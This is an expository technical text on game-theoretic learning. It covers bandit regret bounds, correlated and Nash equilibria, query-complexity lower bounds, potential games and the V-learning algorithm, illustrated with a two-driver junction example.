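Each of the player's own actions adds at most 1. A rare action has a very noisy estimate, but its low probability exactly cancels this. The other players' actions enter only through the number l_t(c), which lies between 0 and 1 no matter how many joint actions could have produced it. The expected regret against any fixed action is therefore at most ln(A_i)/η + η · T · A_i / 2, and the best choice, η = √(2 · ln(A_i) / (T · A_i)), gives

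√(2 · T · A_i · ln A_i)

If a central controller treated each joint action as one action of a single bandit, the same formula would apply with A_1 · ... · A_m in place of A_i. For ten players with ten actions each, that replaces 10 with 10^10.

The bound leaves little room for improvement. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least √(T · A_i)/20 on some problem, even when rewards are random rather than chosen by an adversary. In their problems, each action gives a reward of 1 or 0, and one action's chance of giving 1 is about √(A_i/T) higher than the rest. Any algorithm tries some action no more than T/A_i times, which is too few to tell whether it is the better one.

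### From regret to a coarse correlated equilibrium

Let μ be the distribution that picks one of the T rounds uniformly at random and plays the joint action of that round. If player i deviates to a fixed action b, its gain is

(1/T) · Σ_t [ u_i(b, a_-i^t) − u_i(a^t) ] = (1/T) · Σ_t [ l_t(b_t) − l_t(b) ] ≤ R_T / T

A randomized deviation gains a weighted average of what the fixed actions gain, so it does no better than the best fixed action. By definition, a player's average regret R_T/T is the most that player can gain by deviating from μ. If every player's average regret is at most ε, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, so μ is an ε-approximate CCE.

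The three rounds at the junction are a small example of this. Driver 1 earned 0 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If driver 2 had acted the same way, driver 1 would have earned 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 by always going, so its average regret is 0.5/3 = 0.17. Driver 2 earned 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and would have earned 1.5 by always stopping, so its average regret is also 0.17. A traffic light that picks one of the three rounds at random is therefore a 0.17-approximate CCE.

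The players need shared randomness to play μ, because they must all pick the same round. Their independent learning produces correlation because each player's probabilities depend on earlier rounds that all of them played. The guarantee covers only the average over all rounds, so the players' final probabilities may be far from any equilibrium.

### How many rounds this takes

The bound on average regret, √(2 · A · ln(A) / T), falls to ε when T = 2 · A · ln(A) / ε². For A = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 2 · 10 · 2.303 / 0.01, or about 4,600 rounds, whether there are two players or ten.

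This figure is slightly optimistic because it bounds only the expected regret against each fixed action. The other players react to player i's earlier choices, so the best action in hindsight can differ between runs, and the expected regret against that action can be larger. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call the smaller quantity, which EXP3 controls, pseudo-regret. A bound on the pseudo-regret implies that the average over all possible runs is an ε-approximate CCE, but the players have only one run and need that run's average to be an equilibrium.

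Plain EXP3 doesn't guarantee this with high probability because its loss estimates fluctuate too much. If an action has a probability of 0.0001 and a loss of 1, a single draw adds 10,000 to its estimated total loss, and the player may not choose it again for a very long time. The older remedy, EXP3.P, adds a bonus to the estimates and makes the player choose uniformly at random in a small share of rounds. This forced exploration is wasteful when many actions are bad, because the player must keep trying them even after learning that they are bad.

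Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that forced exploration is unnecessary. His algorithm, EXP3-IX, changes only the second operation of EXP3. For the action just played, the estimate becomes

est_t(b) = l_t(b) / (p_t(b) + γ)

with a small constant γ > 0. This trick, called implicit exploration, comes from Kocák, Neu and colleagues, in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*. *Bandits on graphs and structures* describes it as "merely pretending to explore". It distorts the loss estimates, whereas forced exploration distorts the choice of actions.

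No estimate can now exceed 1/γ. With γ = 0.0014, a reasonable value for ten actions and 60,000 rounds, the rare action above adds about 670 to its total instead of 10,000. But the estimates are now too low on average, because each action's average estimate is its true loss multiplied by p_t(b)/(p_t(b) + γ). The difference is negligible for an action with probability 0.5, but the rare action's average estimate is only about 7% of its true loss. The player therefore treats actions it seldom tries as better than they probably are and returns to them sooner. Neu proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no action's running total exceeds its true total loss by more than ln(A/δ)/(2γ).

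With η = 2γ = √(2 · ln(A) / (A · T)), the regret of EXP3-IX is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

2 · √(2 · T · A · ln A) + (√(2 · T · A / ln A) + 1) · ln(2/δ)

If m players each fail with probability at most δ/m, then all of them succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. So the number of players enters only through ln(2m/δ). For ten actions each, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Players | Joint actions | Rounds |
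|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 70,000 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 98,000 |
| 1,000 | 10^1000 | 201,000 |

Requiring a high-probability guarantee thus adds many more rounds than adding players does. Part of the increase comes from the factor of 2 in front of the first term, which alone quadruples the 4,600 rounds, and the rest comes from ln(2/δ). These are upper bounds, and the players can do better if they choose δ in advance and set η and γ accordingly. By Neu's bound for this case, ten players need about 61,000 rounds, compared with about 202,000 by the corresponding bound for EXP3.P. With ten actions per player, a joint-action method needs about 10^12 rounds for ten players but only about 10,000 for two, before constants and logarithms, so it isn't clear that decoupled learning saves any rounds in the two-player game.

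### Maximum or sum

Player i needs about A_i · ln(A_i) / ε² rounds to bring its own regret down, so players with fewer actions need fewer rounds. They all learn from the same rounds, because each joint action gives every player one observation. The group therefore needs only as many rounds as the player with the most actions. Accordingly, Jin and colleagues say that the number of samples needed for independent learning in one-shot games scales with the largest A_i.

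Other methods collect samples for one player at a time, so the number of samples grows with the sum of the players' action counts. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, study a learner that can look up one player's payoff for any joint action. In each round, every player commits to probabilities over its actions. For player i, the learner draws K joint actions of the other players from these probabilities and looks up the payoff u_i for each of player i's A_i actions against each draw, which takes K · A_i look-ups. Player j needs separate look-ups, in which j's action varies and the other players' actions come from the draw. One round with m players therefore takes K · (A_1 + ... + A_m) look-ups. Each player gets an estimate for all of its actions at once, so it needs fewer rounds than a bandit learner.

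The sum of the action counts also appears when players take turns improving their strategies while the others keep theirs fixed, as in Song and colleagues' algorithm for finding Nash equilibria in a special class of games. For ten players with ten actions each, the maximum is 10 and the sum is 100. If one player has 100 actions and nine have two, the maximum is 100 and the sum is 118. The sum is never more than m times the maximum, which is a small gap compared with the one between either of them and the product.

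### Swap regret and correlated equilibria

A CCE can be a poor description of sensible behaviour. If two players of rock-paper-scissors cycle through the six joint actions that are not ties, as in the earlier example, neither has any regret, yet each would have gained by playing rock whenever it played paper. Swap regret takes such replacements into account. It compares the player's loss with the loss under the best swap rule φ, which replaces each action b by some φ(b) throughout:

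max over φ of Σ_t [ l_t(b_t) − l_t(φ(b_t)) ]

If every player's average swap regret is at most ε, then μ is an ε-approximate CE. The proof is the same as for a CCE, with φ(b_t) in place of b.

In 2007, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn an ordinary bandit algorithm into one with low swap regret. The player keeps A copies of the algorithm, one for each action. In every round copy b proposes probabilities q_b over all actions, and the player looks for a distribution p that satisfies

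p(c) = Σ_b p(b) · q_b(c) for every action c

Drawing an action from p is then the same as drawing a copy b from p and following its proposal. The player assigns each copy b a fraction p(b) of the loss. Copy b's regret limits how much the player could have gained by replacing action b with any one other action, so the sum of these regrets limits the gain from a swap rule that specifies a replacement for every action.

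If each of the A copies had a regret of √(2 · T · A · ln A), the total would be A times as large, and the number of rounds needed would grow with A³. That was the original bound for bandits. The bound can be tightened because the copies share the T rounds. If copy b is responsible for T_b rounds and its regret is about √(A · T_b · ln A), the total is largest when every T_b equals T/A, which gives A · √(T · ln A). This reduces the number of rounds needed to about A² · ln(A) / ε², which Jin and colleagues match. Ignoring constants, a CE therefore takes A times as many rounds as a CCE.

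In 2023, Peng and Rubinstein found a different method, as did Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues independently in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*. The player runs d ordinary low-regret algorithms on different time scales and plays the average of their d proposed distributions. The slowest algorithm changes its distribution only M times in the whole run. The next restarts in each of these M periods and changes its distribution M times within it, and so on, so the run has T = M^d rounds.

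To see why this works, let R_k be the average reward of the algorithms on level k, where level 0 is the slowest. Let S_k be the average reward of someone who may pick the best fixed action separately for each period over which a level-k algorithm runs. Low ordinary regret means that S_k − R_k ≤ ε. A level-k algorithm keeps its distribution constant during each period of the next level, so no swap rule can raise its reward above S_{k+1}. The swap regret of the average is therefore at most

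(1/d) · Σ_k (S_{k+1} − R_k) = (1/d) · Σ_k (S_k − R_k) + (S_d − S_0)/d ≤ ε + 1/d

The intermediate terms cancel, and the number of actions affects only the ordinary regret on each level. That regret is small after about ln(A)/ε² changes if the player learns the payoffs of all its actions in every round. Dagan and colleagues also give a bandit version. In each round, the player picks a level at random, draws an action from that level's distribution, and passes the result only to that level. Each period is A times as long, to allow time to try all the actions.

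Without constants, the number of rounds needed compares as follows:

| | Player sees the payoffs of all its actions | Player sees only the payoff it received |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regret | ln(A) / ε² | A · ln(A) / ε² |
| Swap regret before 2023 | A · ln(A) / ε² | A² · ln(A) / ε² |
| Swap regret, Dagan and colleagues | (ln(A) / ε²)^O(1/ε) | A · (ln(A) / ε)^O(1/ε) |

The exponent O(1/ε), some constant times 1/ε, makes the method useless for small games. In Peng and Rubinstein's proof, the number of rounds is (16 · ln(A) / ε²)^(2/ε), which is about 10^71 for ten actions and ε = 0.1. Even for ε = 0.5, this is fewer than A · ln(A) / ε² rounds only if a player has tens of billions of actions. Some games have that many. In poker, for instance, a complete plan for every possible hand counts as one action, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the size of the game.

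No algorithm can have a much better dependence on ε while keeping the number of rounds well below A. Peng and Rubinstein construct an adversary that forces an average swap regret of at least about 1/ln(T) on every algorithm until T is nearly as large as A, even if the player sees all payoffs. Reaching ε therefore takes on the order of e^(1/ε) rounds. A lower bound from 2024 shows the same difficulty in games with many decision points, and *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) shows it in bandit problems where an action is a combination of d yes-or-no choices. In these problems, the average swap regret can stay above about 1/(ln T)^6 unless T is exponential in a power of d. These results all assume that the learner faces an adversary. Players who all want to reach an equilibrium may do better, and a planner who knows the payoffs can compute a CE by other means.

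### Faster convergence with full feedback

The literature also contains much faster rates, but they assume that after each round every player learns the expected payoff of each of its actions against the others' current probabilities. Exponential weights then needs about ln(A)/ε² rounds, because without importance weighting there is no variance term of size A. The dependence on ε can also be improved if all players use a suitable algorithm. The usual technique, called optimism, counts the latest payoffs twice, the second time as a forecast of the next ones. The forecast is mostly right when the other players are also learning, because they change their probabilities slowly. Optimism gives no improvement against an adversary.

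Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, extend such a method to games with states. After T iterations, the average policy is a CCE with an error of order (ln A_max)² · ln(T) / T. The best earlier rate for a CCE in Markov games was (ln T)^5 / T. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes little more than ten times as many iterations with their method, compared with a hundred times as many when the error shrinks like 1/√T.

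These iterations, however, use oracles instead of samples. Yorulmaz and Basar assume one oracle that returns a player's expected reward for any state and own action, averaged over the other players' actions, and another that returns the distribution of the next state. This is reasonable if the game is known and the task is to compute an equilibrium. Players who must learn by playing would need to estimate these averages. Estimating one to within ε takes about 1/ε² samples, so a single iteration at a single state takes player i about A_i/ε² samples. In a one-shot game, an entire run of EXP3 needs only a logarithmic factor more samples than that.

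## Which equilibria can be learned without trying every joint action

Independent bandit learners reach a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of a one-shot game after a number of rounds that barely depends on how many players there are. No algorithm, independent or centralized, can do the same for Nash equilibria in general. Some games with m players and only two actions per player require at least 2^(c·m) samples to find an approximate Nash equilibrium, for some constant c > 0.

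### Payoff queries

Researchers usually state these lower bounds in terms of payoff queries. In each query, the learner picks a joint action a for all the players and sees their exact payoffs, u_1(a), ..., u_m(a). The learner has unlimited computing power. In a one-shot game with fixed payoffs, a query gives the same information as a round of play, so Song and colleagues use the query bounds as sample bounds. With two actions per player, 2^m queries reveal the whole game, and the question is whether a learner can find an equilibrium with far fewer.

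The difficulty is entirely in finding an equilibrium, since checking a proposed one takes a number of queries polynomial in the number of players. Hart and Nisan (2013) point out in *The Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* that one can sample the other players' actions from their proposed strategies and estimate what each of a player's actions would earn against them.

Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved the first exponential bounds in 2010, in a related model where each player knows its own payoffs and the players exchange messages. According to *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018), their bounds cover pure Nash equilibria, in which nobody randomizes, and exact mixed ones. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) extends the exponential bound to approximate equilibria. This matters for decoupled learning because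 m players with two actions each send at most m bits per round if they communicate only through their actions. They could therefore need exponentially many rounds even if every player knew its own payoff function from the start.

### Hiding the equilibrium at the end of a path

Babichenko (2013), in *Query Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved an exponential lower bound on the number of queries that holds for randomized algorithms and a constant ε. The bound applies to well-supported equilibria, in which every action a player uses must earn within ε of the best action. An ordinary ε-approximate equilibrium only requires the player's average payoff to be within ε of the best. A player who uses the best action 99% of the time and an action that earns 1 less the rest of the time meets the ordinary condition with ε = 0.01, but not the well-supported one.

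The proof turns the search for an equilibrium into the search for the end of a hidden path:

1. Take a continuous function f from an n-dimensional cube to itself. Two groups of n players each choose a point of the cube, one coordinate per player. The first group's players want to match the second group's point y, and the second group's players want to match f(x), where x is the first group's point. Everybody is satisfied only if x = y = f(x), so an equilibrium reveals a fixed point of f.
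2. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis had shown in 1989 how to build such a function from a path along the edges of a cube. Near the path, f pushes points along it. Far from the path, f pushes them in a default direction. Only at the end of the path is there a fixed point.
3. The end of the path is hard to find. A query far from the path shows only the default push, while a query on the path reveals just the next stretch.

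Hart and Nisan's version of the third step hides the path by making it a random walk of n · 2^(n/3) steps on a cube with 2^n corners. For n = 60, that is about 63 million steps among 10^18 corners, so a random guess hits the walk less than once in ten billion tries. Following the walk doesn't allow any shortcuts either, because after n² steps it is at an almost uniformly random corner, and its current position gives practically no information about which one.

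Babichenko acknowledges that the constants in his bound are very poor. For two actions per player, the bound is about 2^(m/22170) with ε equal to one in 14 million, which is less than two queries for any game with fewer than 22,170 players. With 3,609 actions per player, the bound is 16 · 2^(m/6) / m^4, which reaches 100 queries at about 200 players. These results establish how the number of queries grows with the number of players, but not that any particular ten-player game is hard.

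For ordinary approximate equilibria, Babichenko's argument works only if ε is at most about 1/m. Moving each player's probability away from bad actions can convert an ordinary equilibrium into a well-supported one, but each move slightly changes the other players' payoffs, and these changes add up across the m players.

Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, got around this with majority votes. They replace each player with a group, and each member's payoff is calculated as if every other group had played its majority action. With two actions, if one is 4ε worse than the other, a member in an ε-approximate equilibrium can play it at most a quarter of the time, since it would otherwise lose more than ε. For 100 original players and ε = 0.01, each group has 80 members. The chance that at least half of them pick the bad action is below 1 in 20,000,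 so removing bad actions from the majorities changes almost nothing. The new game has about log(m) times as many players, which weakens the bound to 2^Ω(m/log m).

Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, removed the logarithm. In the older construction, neighbouring points of the path differ in a single coordinate, so a point in the middle of the path is already nearly fixed in all the others. Rubinstein encodes each point with an error-correcting code, so any two code words differ in a constant fraction of their coordinates. The function must then move many coordinates at once, and even a point that is approximately fixed in most coordinates is hard to find. This gives the full 2^Ω(m) bound for ordinary approximate equilibria, even if a small fraction of the players may behave arbitrarily.

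### Correlated equilibria are easier to find, with two conditions

Averaging explains much of the difference between CE and Nash equilibria. The conditions for a CE or a CCE are linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so a learner can satisfy them on average over many rounds. This doesn't work for Nash equilibria. At the junction, (go, stop) and (stop, go) are both Nash equilibria, but their average, the traffic light, is a CE and not a Nash equilibrium.

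Hart and Nisan show that the advantage of correlated equilibria disappears unless the algorithm may randomize and an approximate answer is good enough. For two actions per player and a fixed ε, the numbers of queries are:

| | Randomized algorithm | Deterministic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate CE | about m · log(m) | exponential in m |
| Exact CE | exponential in m | exponential in m |

The small entry comes from regret minimization. For m players with A actions each, Hart and Nisan bound the expected number of queries by 32 · m · A · ln(2mA) / ε². With ten players, ten actions each and ε = 0.1, the bound is 1.7 million queries, compared with 10^10 joint actions. With ten players and two actions each, it is 236,000, although 1,024 queries would reveal the whole game. At this ε and with two actions each, the bound falls below the number of joint actions at about 20 players.

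We can see why a deterministic algorithm fails by treating the joint actions as corners of an m-dimensional cube. Each edge connects two joint actions that differ in one player's action. That player earns 1 at one end and 0 at the other, and an arrow along the edge points to the end that earns 1. A 1/2-approximate CE must include some joint action at which at least a quarter of the arrows point inwards, because otherwise the players would gain too much, on average, by switching.

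An adversary can answer each query by making every undecided arrow at that corner point outwards. A queried corner then has an inward arrow only from neighbours that were queried earlier. To succeed, the algorithm must query enough of some corner's neighbours before the corner itself, but any set of fewer than about 2^(m/8) corners has too few edges between them for this to happen. The adversary can prepare a single game with all these answers in advance because it can predict a deterministic algorithm's queries. The result also covers CCE, which are the same as CE when each player has two actions.

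For exact equilibria, Hart and Nisan hide the end of a random walk among the joint actions, as described above. At every joint action except the end of the walk, the players' gains from switching add up to a positive number. In an exact CE the average of this sum can't be positive, so the equilibrium must put positive probability on the end of the walk. Running a regret-minimizing algorithm for longer and rounding the result doesn't avoid this problem, because that would require an exponentially small ε. However, the proof uses payoffs with very many digits, and it counts the number of joint actions in the output toward the algorithm's complexity. Hart and Nisan leave open whether exact equilibria are equally hard to find when all payoffs are 0 or 1. The remaining entry, for exact equilibria and deterministic algorithms, comes from Babichenko and Barman's *Query Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium*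 (2013).

More informative queries make a CE easier to find, but not a Nash equilibrium. If a query can return the players' expected payoffs when they randomize independently, a deterministic algorithm can find an exact CE with polynomially many queries, because one answer can summarize all 2^m payoffs. Babichenko shows that if the answers contain a small error, finding an approximate well-supported Nash equilibrium still takes exponentially many queries, even when the learner may query any distribution over joint actions.

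### Why single-agent measures miss the difference

The decision-estimation coefficient is a general measure of how hard a problem is for a single learner. Roughly, it is the largest loss the learner can still suffer in an environment that its data can't distinguish from a given reference environment. If the number of possible environments isn't too large, the coefficient determines the number of samples needed, up to logarithmic factors. *On the Complexity of Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Foster, Foster and colleagues, 2023) extends the coefficient to several players by replacing the learner's loss with the sum of what the players could gain by deviating.

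In a one-shot game, the extended coefficient grows no faster than m times the sum of the action counts. Foster and colleagues show this by summing over single-player problems in which the other players are part of the environment. But the number of samples also depends on how many candidate games the learner has to tell apart. Their upper bound contains the logarithm of this number, which is about A^m because a game has a separate payoff for every joint action.

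For CE and CCE, Foster and colleagues can replace this term with the logarithm of the number of each player's deviations, which for a CCE is only about log(A). (The theorem gives good bounds for one-shot games but not for Markov games.) They show that this replacement is impossible for Nash equilibria. Using the query bounds above, they describe games with two deviations per player and a small coefficient in which finding an equilibrium still takes exponentially many samples.

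A second difference appears even with two players. A single learner observes the reward it wants to maximize. Players looking for an equilibrium want to make the gains from deviating small, but they don't observe these gains in any round of play. Foster and colleagues prove that learning an equilibrium is essentially equivalent to a single-agent problem in which the agent never sees its own reward.

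As a result, a complexity measure can assign the same value to two classes of games that differ in difficulty. Foster and colleagues construct two classes of two-player zero-sum games with the same expected payoffs and the same statistical distances between the games in each class. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning takes about 1/ε rounds in one class and 1/ε² in the other, or 100 and 10,000 rounds for ε = 0.01. Any measure that uses only the payoffs and these distances has the same value for both classes.

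### When a CCE gives a Nash equilibrium

The lower bounds are for the worst game with a given number of players and actions. Some classes of games have enough structure that these bounds don't apply.

In a polymatrix game, each pair of players plays a separate two-player game. Each player uses the same action in all of its games, and its payoff is the sum of its payoffs from those games. If all the players' payoffs add up to zero for every joint action, then any CCE yields a Nash equilibrium when each player independently draws its action from its own marginal distribution in the CCE.

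To prove this, let μ be an ε-approximate CCE and let x_i be the distribution of player i's own action under μ. If player i deviates to action b, its payoff is a sum over pairs. Each term depends on only one other player's distribution, so it doesn't matter how μ correlates the others with one another. The CCE condition therefore becomes

u_i(b, x_-i) ≤ E_μ[u_i] + ε

where x_-i means that the others act independently. Now add this up over all players, with each choosing its best b. The expected payoffs on the right cancel because the game is zero-sum:

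Σ_i max over b of u_i(b, x_-i) ≤ m · ε

If everybody plays x independently, the payoffs also add up to zero. The left side then equals the sum of what each player could gain by deviating from x. None of these gains is negative, so none can be larger than m · ε, and x is an mε-approximate Nash equilibrium. To get an error of ε, the players must find a CCE with error ε/m, which takes m² times as many rounds of bandit learning. Ten players need 100 times as many rounds, but they avoid trying billions of joint actions.

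The simplest case is two-player zero-sum games, where the players' individual action frequencies in a CCE form a Nash equilibrium, a fact Nash-VI relies on. In the CCE of rock-paper-scissors that avoids ties, for example, each player plays every action a third of the time, which is the Nash equilibrium. The argument also works in two-player zero-sum Markov games, with whole policies in place of actions. With more players, it can fail in Markov games even if each player's reward is a sum of two-player payoffs, because the next state may depend on the whole joint action. Learning without trying every joint action also depends on accepting an approximate equilibrium. *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* (2013) proves that finding an exact Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game with k actions per player takes k² queries, as many as there are joint actions.

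Both conditions are necessary. With three or more players, the zero-sum condition doesn't help by itself, because any game can be made zero-sum by adding a player who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of all the others. In a polymatrix game that isn't zero-sum, the players can collect enough data and still have no efficient way to find an equilibrium. Babichenko cites a result by Goldberg and Roth that games with a short description need only polynomially many queries, which includes polymatrix games because a payoff table for each pair of players describes them fully. He also cites Rubinstein's proof that computing an approximate well-supported equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-hard.

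### Potential games and Nash-CA

A game is a potential game if a single function Φ tracks every player's incentives. Whenever one player changes its policy, its own value changes by the same amount as Φ:

V_i(π_i', π_-i) − V_i(π_i, π_-i) = Φ(π_i', π_-i) − Φ(π_i, π_-i)

The one-shot junction game is a potential game. Its potential Φ is 0.5 if exactly one driver goes and 0 otherwise. A driver who switches from stopping to going gains 0.5 if the other stops and loses 0.5 if the other goes, and Φ changes by the same amount. Games in which all players share the same reward are also potential games, with the common value as Φ.

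If one player improves its own value while the others stay put, Φ goes up. Since Φ can't rise forever, the improvements must end, and at that point nobody can gain by deviating. Song and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for Markov games, Nash Coordinate Ascent (Nash-CA). It starts from arbitrary deterministic policies and repeats the following steps:

1. Play the current joint policy for about H²/ε² episodes to estimate each player's value.
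2. For each player in turn, keep the others' policies fixed and let this player run a single-agent learning algorithm for about H^3 · S · A_i / ε² episodes. Play the resulting policy against the others for another H²/ε² episodes to estimate how much the player has gained.
3. If the largest estimated gain is more than ε/2, that player adopts its new policy and the others keep their old ones. Otherwise stop and return the current joint policy.

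Only one player may switch at a time. If both drivers at the junction are stopping, each finds that it would gain 0.5 by going, but if both switched, they would collide. If only driver 1 switches, Φ rises from 0 to 0.5, and in the next round neither driver wants to switch.

Allowing for errors in the estimates, every switch raises Φ by at least about ε/4. If Φ lies between 0 and Φ_max, the algorithm stops after at most 4 · Φ_max / ε rounds. Each round needs about H^3 · S · (A_1 + ... + A_m) / ε² episodes because the players learn one after another. Multiplying the two gives the total:

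Φ_max · H^3 · S · (A_1 + ... + A_m) / ε³ episodes

Φ_max is at most m · H. For a one-shot game with ten players, ten actions each and ε = 0.1, the formula gives at most a million rounds of play, ignoring constants and logarithms, while a joint-action method needs about 10^12. The third factor of 1/ε arises because the single-agent learning starts again after every switch. Earlier policy-gradient methods, in which the players adjust their policies in small steps, needed a number of samples that grew as 1/ε^6. Song and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order H² · (A_1 + ... + A_m) / ε² for finding a pure Nash equilibrium, the kind Nash-CA returns. Any method for finding one must therefore depend on the sum of the action counts, but it may be possible to remove the extra factor of 1/ε.

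Nash-CA requires more coordination between players than bandit learning. The players have to agree on whose turn it is to learn, hold their policies fixed while another player learns, and compare their gains to decide who switches policies.

More specific structure can reduce the number of samples further. In congestion games, players choose routes through a network, and the delay on each connection depends on how many players use it. *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries* studies the case where all players have the same start and destination and the network has no cycles. A learner can then find a Nash equilibrium using one query per player for each connection. For 20 players and 50 connections, that is 1,000 queries, enough to work out every payoff in the game.

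### What an equilibrium can be worth

A CCE can consist entirely of actions that no sensible player would choose. Suppose that drivers at the junction can also honk, whether they go or stop, and that honking lowers a driver's payoff by 0.1 and has no other effect. Honking is then strictly dominated, because the same action without honking is always better. Now suppose the traffic light from before also signals both drivers to honk every time. A driver who obeys it earns 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 on average. A driver who decides to ignore the light before seeing it earns 0.5 on average, whether by always going or always stopping. Neither driver gains by deviating, so this is an exact CCE in which everyone always plays a dominated action. The same is true for any honking penalty up to 0.25.

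A CE rules this out, since a driver told to go and honk could just go. EXP3 would also learn to stop honking, because its running total for an action grows by 0.1 more per round, on average, with honking than without. But neither low regret alone nor the definition of a CCE rules out honking.

Nash equilibria can be just as bad, even when all players want the same thing. Consider a team of m players with two actions each. One hidden joint action gives every player a reward of 1, and all the others give 0. If two or more players' actions differ from the hidden joint action, no single player can reach the reward by switching, so the team's joint action is an exact Nash equilibrium. The only joint actions that aren't equilibria are the m in which exactly one player's action differs. With 20 players, 1,048,556 of the 1,048,576 joint actions are Nash equilibria, and all but one of those give zero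 reward.

The good equilibrium of this game is very hard to find, although finding some equilibrium is easy. Each failed trial rules out only one joint action, so if every joint action is equally likely to be the hidden one, even a central controller needs about 2^m / 2 trials on average, or roughly 500,000 for 20 players and 500 million for 30. Nash-CA would most likely start at a worthless equilibrium and return it because no player can improve by deviating alone, which its guarantee allows. The guarantees that avoid the product of the action counts cover only finding some equilibrium, which is of little use in this game.

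This game is an extreme case because the reward for a wrong joint action doesn't reveal which players matched the hidden one. If the team instead earned the fraction of players who match, each player could find its correct action by trying both actions while the others keep theirs fixed. This would take m + 1 trials in total, and the hidden joint action would be the only equilibrium.

Hints can also point the wrong way. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier studied this in 1998, in some of the first experiments on independent reinforcement learners in team games. One of their examples is the climbing game, in which both players receive the payoff shown:

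| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

While both players explore at random, the first row and column look bad because each has an average payoff of −6.3. Row 3 and column 3 have the best averages, so the players first settle there, with a payoff of 5. The row player can then improve the payoff to 6 by switching to row 2, and the column player can then improve it to 7 by switching to column 2. They are then stuck because a player who moves towards the 11 alone gets −30. Claus and Boutilier's learners climbed this way and typically stopped at 7. Keeping records of joint actions may not solve this, since learners that did so in a simpler coordination game converged only slightly faster than independent ones.

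## V-learning: a bandit for each state and step

In a one-shot game, an action's loss in a round depends only on what the other players do in that round. In a Markov game, it also depends on the next state and on how much the player can earn from there. At the junction, a driver who collides at step 1 also misses the reward of step 2. The size of that reward depends on how both drivers behave at step 2, which they are still learning.

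V-learning deals with this by running a separate adversarial bandit algorithm for each state-step pair. The loss it passes to each bandit includes an estimate of the next state's value, which the player keeps updating as it plays.

### Treating whole policies as actions

A simpler idea would be to treat the Markov game as a one-shot game. Each episode is one round, each of a player's deterministic policies is one action, and every player runs EXP3. After enough episodes, no player could gain much by switching to another of these policies.

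However, the number of episodes EXP3 needs grows in proportion to the number of policies. A deterministic Markov policy picks one of A_i actions for each of the H · S combinations of step and state, so there are A_i^(H · S) such policies. At the junction there are 2^4 = 16, but with ten actions, ten states and ten steps there are 10^100.

A better algorithm could share information between policies, since one episode gives information about every policy that would have made the same choices. This may reduce the number of samples needed, but it probably can't reduce the computing time enough. Bai and colleagues show that keeping regret low over whole policies against an arbitrary opponent is as hard as learning parity with noise, even in a game with two states and two actions per player. In that problem, a learner sees random strings of bits and is told, for each string, whether a hidden subset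 of the positions contains an odd number of ones. Some of these answers are wrong, and the learner has to find the subset. Researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can do this, and some cryptographic schemes rely on that conjecture.

V-learning avoids the problem because its guarantee applies to a joint policy that the players assemble afterwards from pieces of what they played. It does not guarantee low regret over whole policies.

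### The algorithm, line by line

For every state s and step h, player i stores three things:

- an estimate V_up(s, h), which starts at H + 1 − h, the most that anyone can earn from step h onwards
- a counter n of its visits to s at step h
- an adversarial bandit algorithm over its own A_i actions, which starts with equal probabilities

Whenever the player is in state s at step h, it carries out five operations:

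1. Draw an action from the bandit's current probabilities for (s, h), play it, and observe the reward r and the next state s'.
2. Increase the counter n by 1.
3. Update a running estimate: V_raw(s, h) ← (1 − α_n) · V_raw(s, h) + α_n · [ r + V_up(s', h+1) + bonus ]
4. Truncate it: V_up(s, h) ← min{ V_raw(s, h), H + 1 − h }
5. Pass the loss [ H − r − V_up(s', h+1) ] / H to the bandit at (s, h), which then changes its probabilities.

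After the last step, V_up is 0. The learning rate is α_n = (H + 1)/(H + n), as in Nash Q-learning. The bonus is √(H^3 · A_i / n), up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The third operation is nearly the same as the update in Nash Q-learning, except that it changes the entry for a state instead of the entry for a joint action. Every visit to the state therefore updates that entry, whichever actions the players chose. The bonus has to be larger, because it must allow for the possibility that the player has mostly been choosing poor actions, as well as the noise in the outcomes of one joint action that the Nash Q-learning bonus covers. A bandit algorithm needs more visits to rule out this possibility if it has more actions to try, which is why A_i appears in the bonus.

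Truncation keeps the large bonuses early in training from inflating the estimates for earlier steps. It also keeps r + V_up(s', h+1) at or below H, so the loss in the fifth operation lies between 0 and 1, as the bandit algorithm requires. V_up is still high at rarely visited states, so actions that lead to them get a low loss, which makes the players explore.

These operations don't use the other players' actions or rewards. A player doesn't need to know that others exist, although every player must be able to see the current state. Jin and colleagues note that each new sample takes only a fixed number of operations and one bandit update, whereas Nash-VI solves a matrix game at every state.

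### Two collisions at the junction

Suppose both drivers at the junction run V-learning with H = 2. V_up starts at 2 in both states at step 1 and at 1 in both states at step 2. The bonus is only 0.1/√n, to make the changes visible. In each of the first two episodes, both drivers go at step 1 and collide.

In episode 1, driver 1 earns 0 and finds the junction jammed. It hasn't learned yet what this state is worth, so V_up(jammed, 2) = 1. Since α_1 = 3/3 = 1, the new sample completely replaces the initial estimate:

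V_raw(open, 1) = 0 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.1

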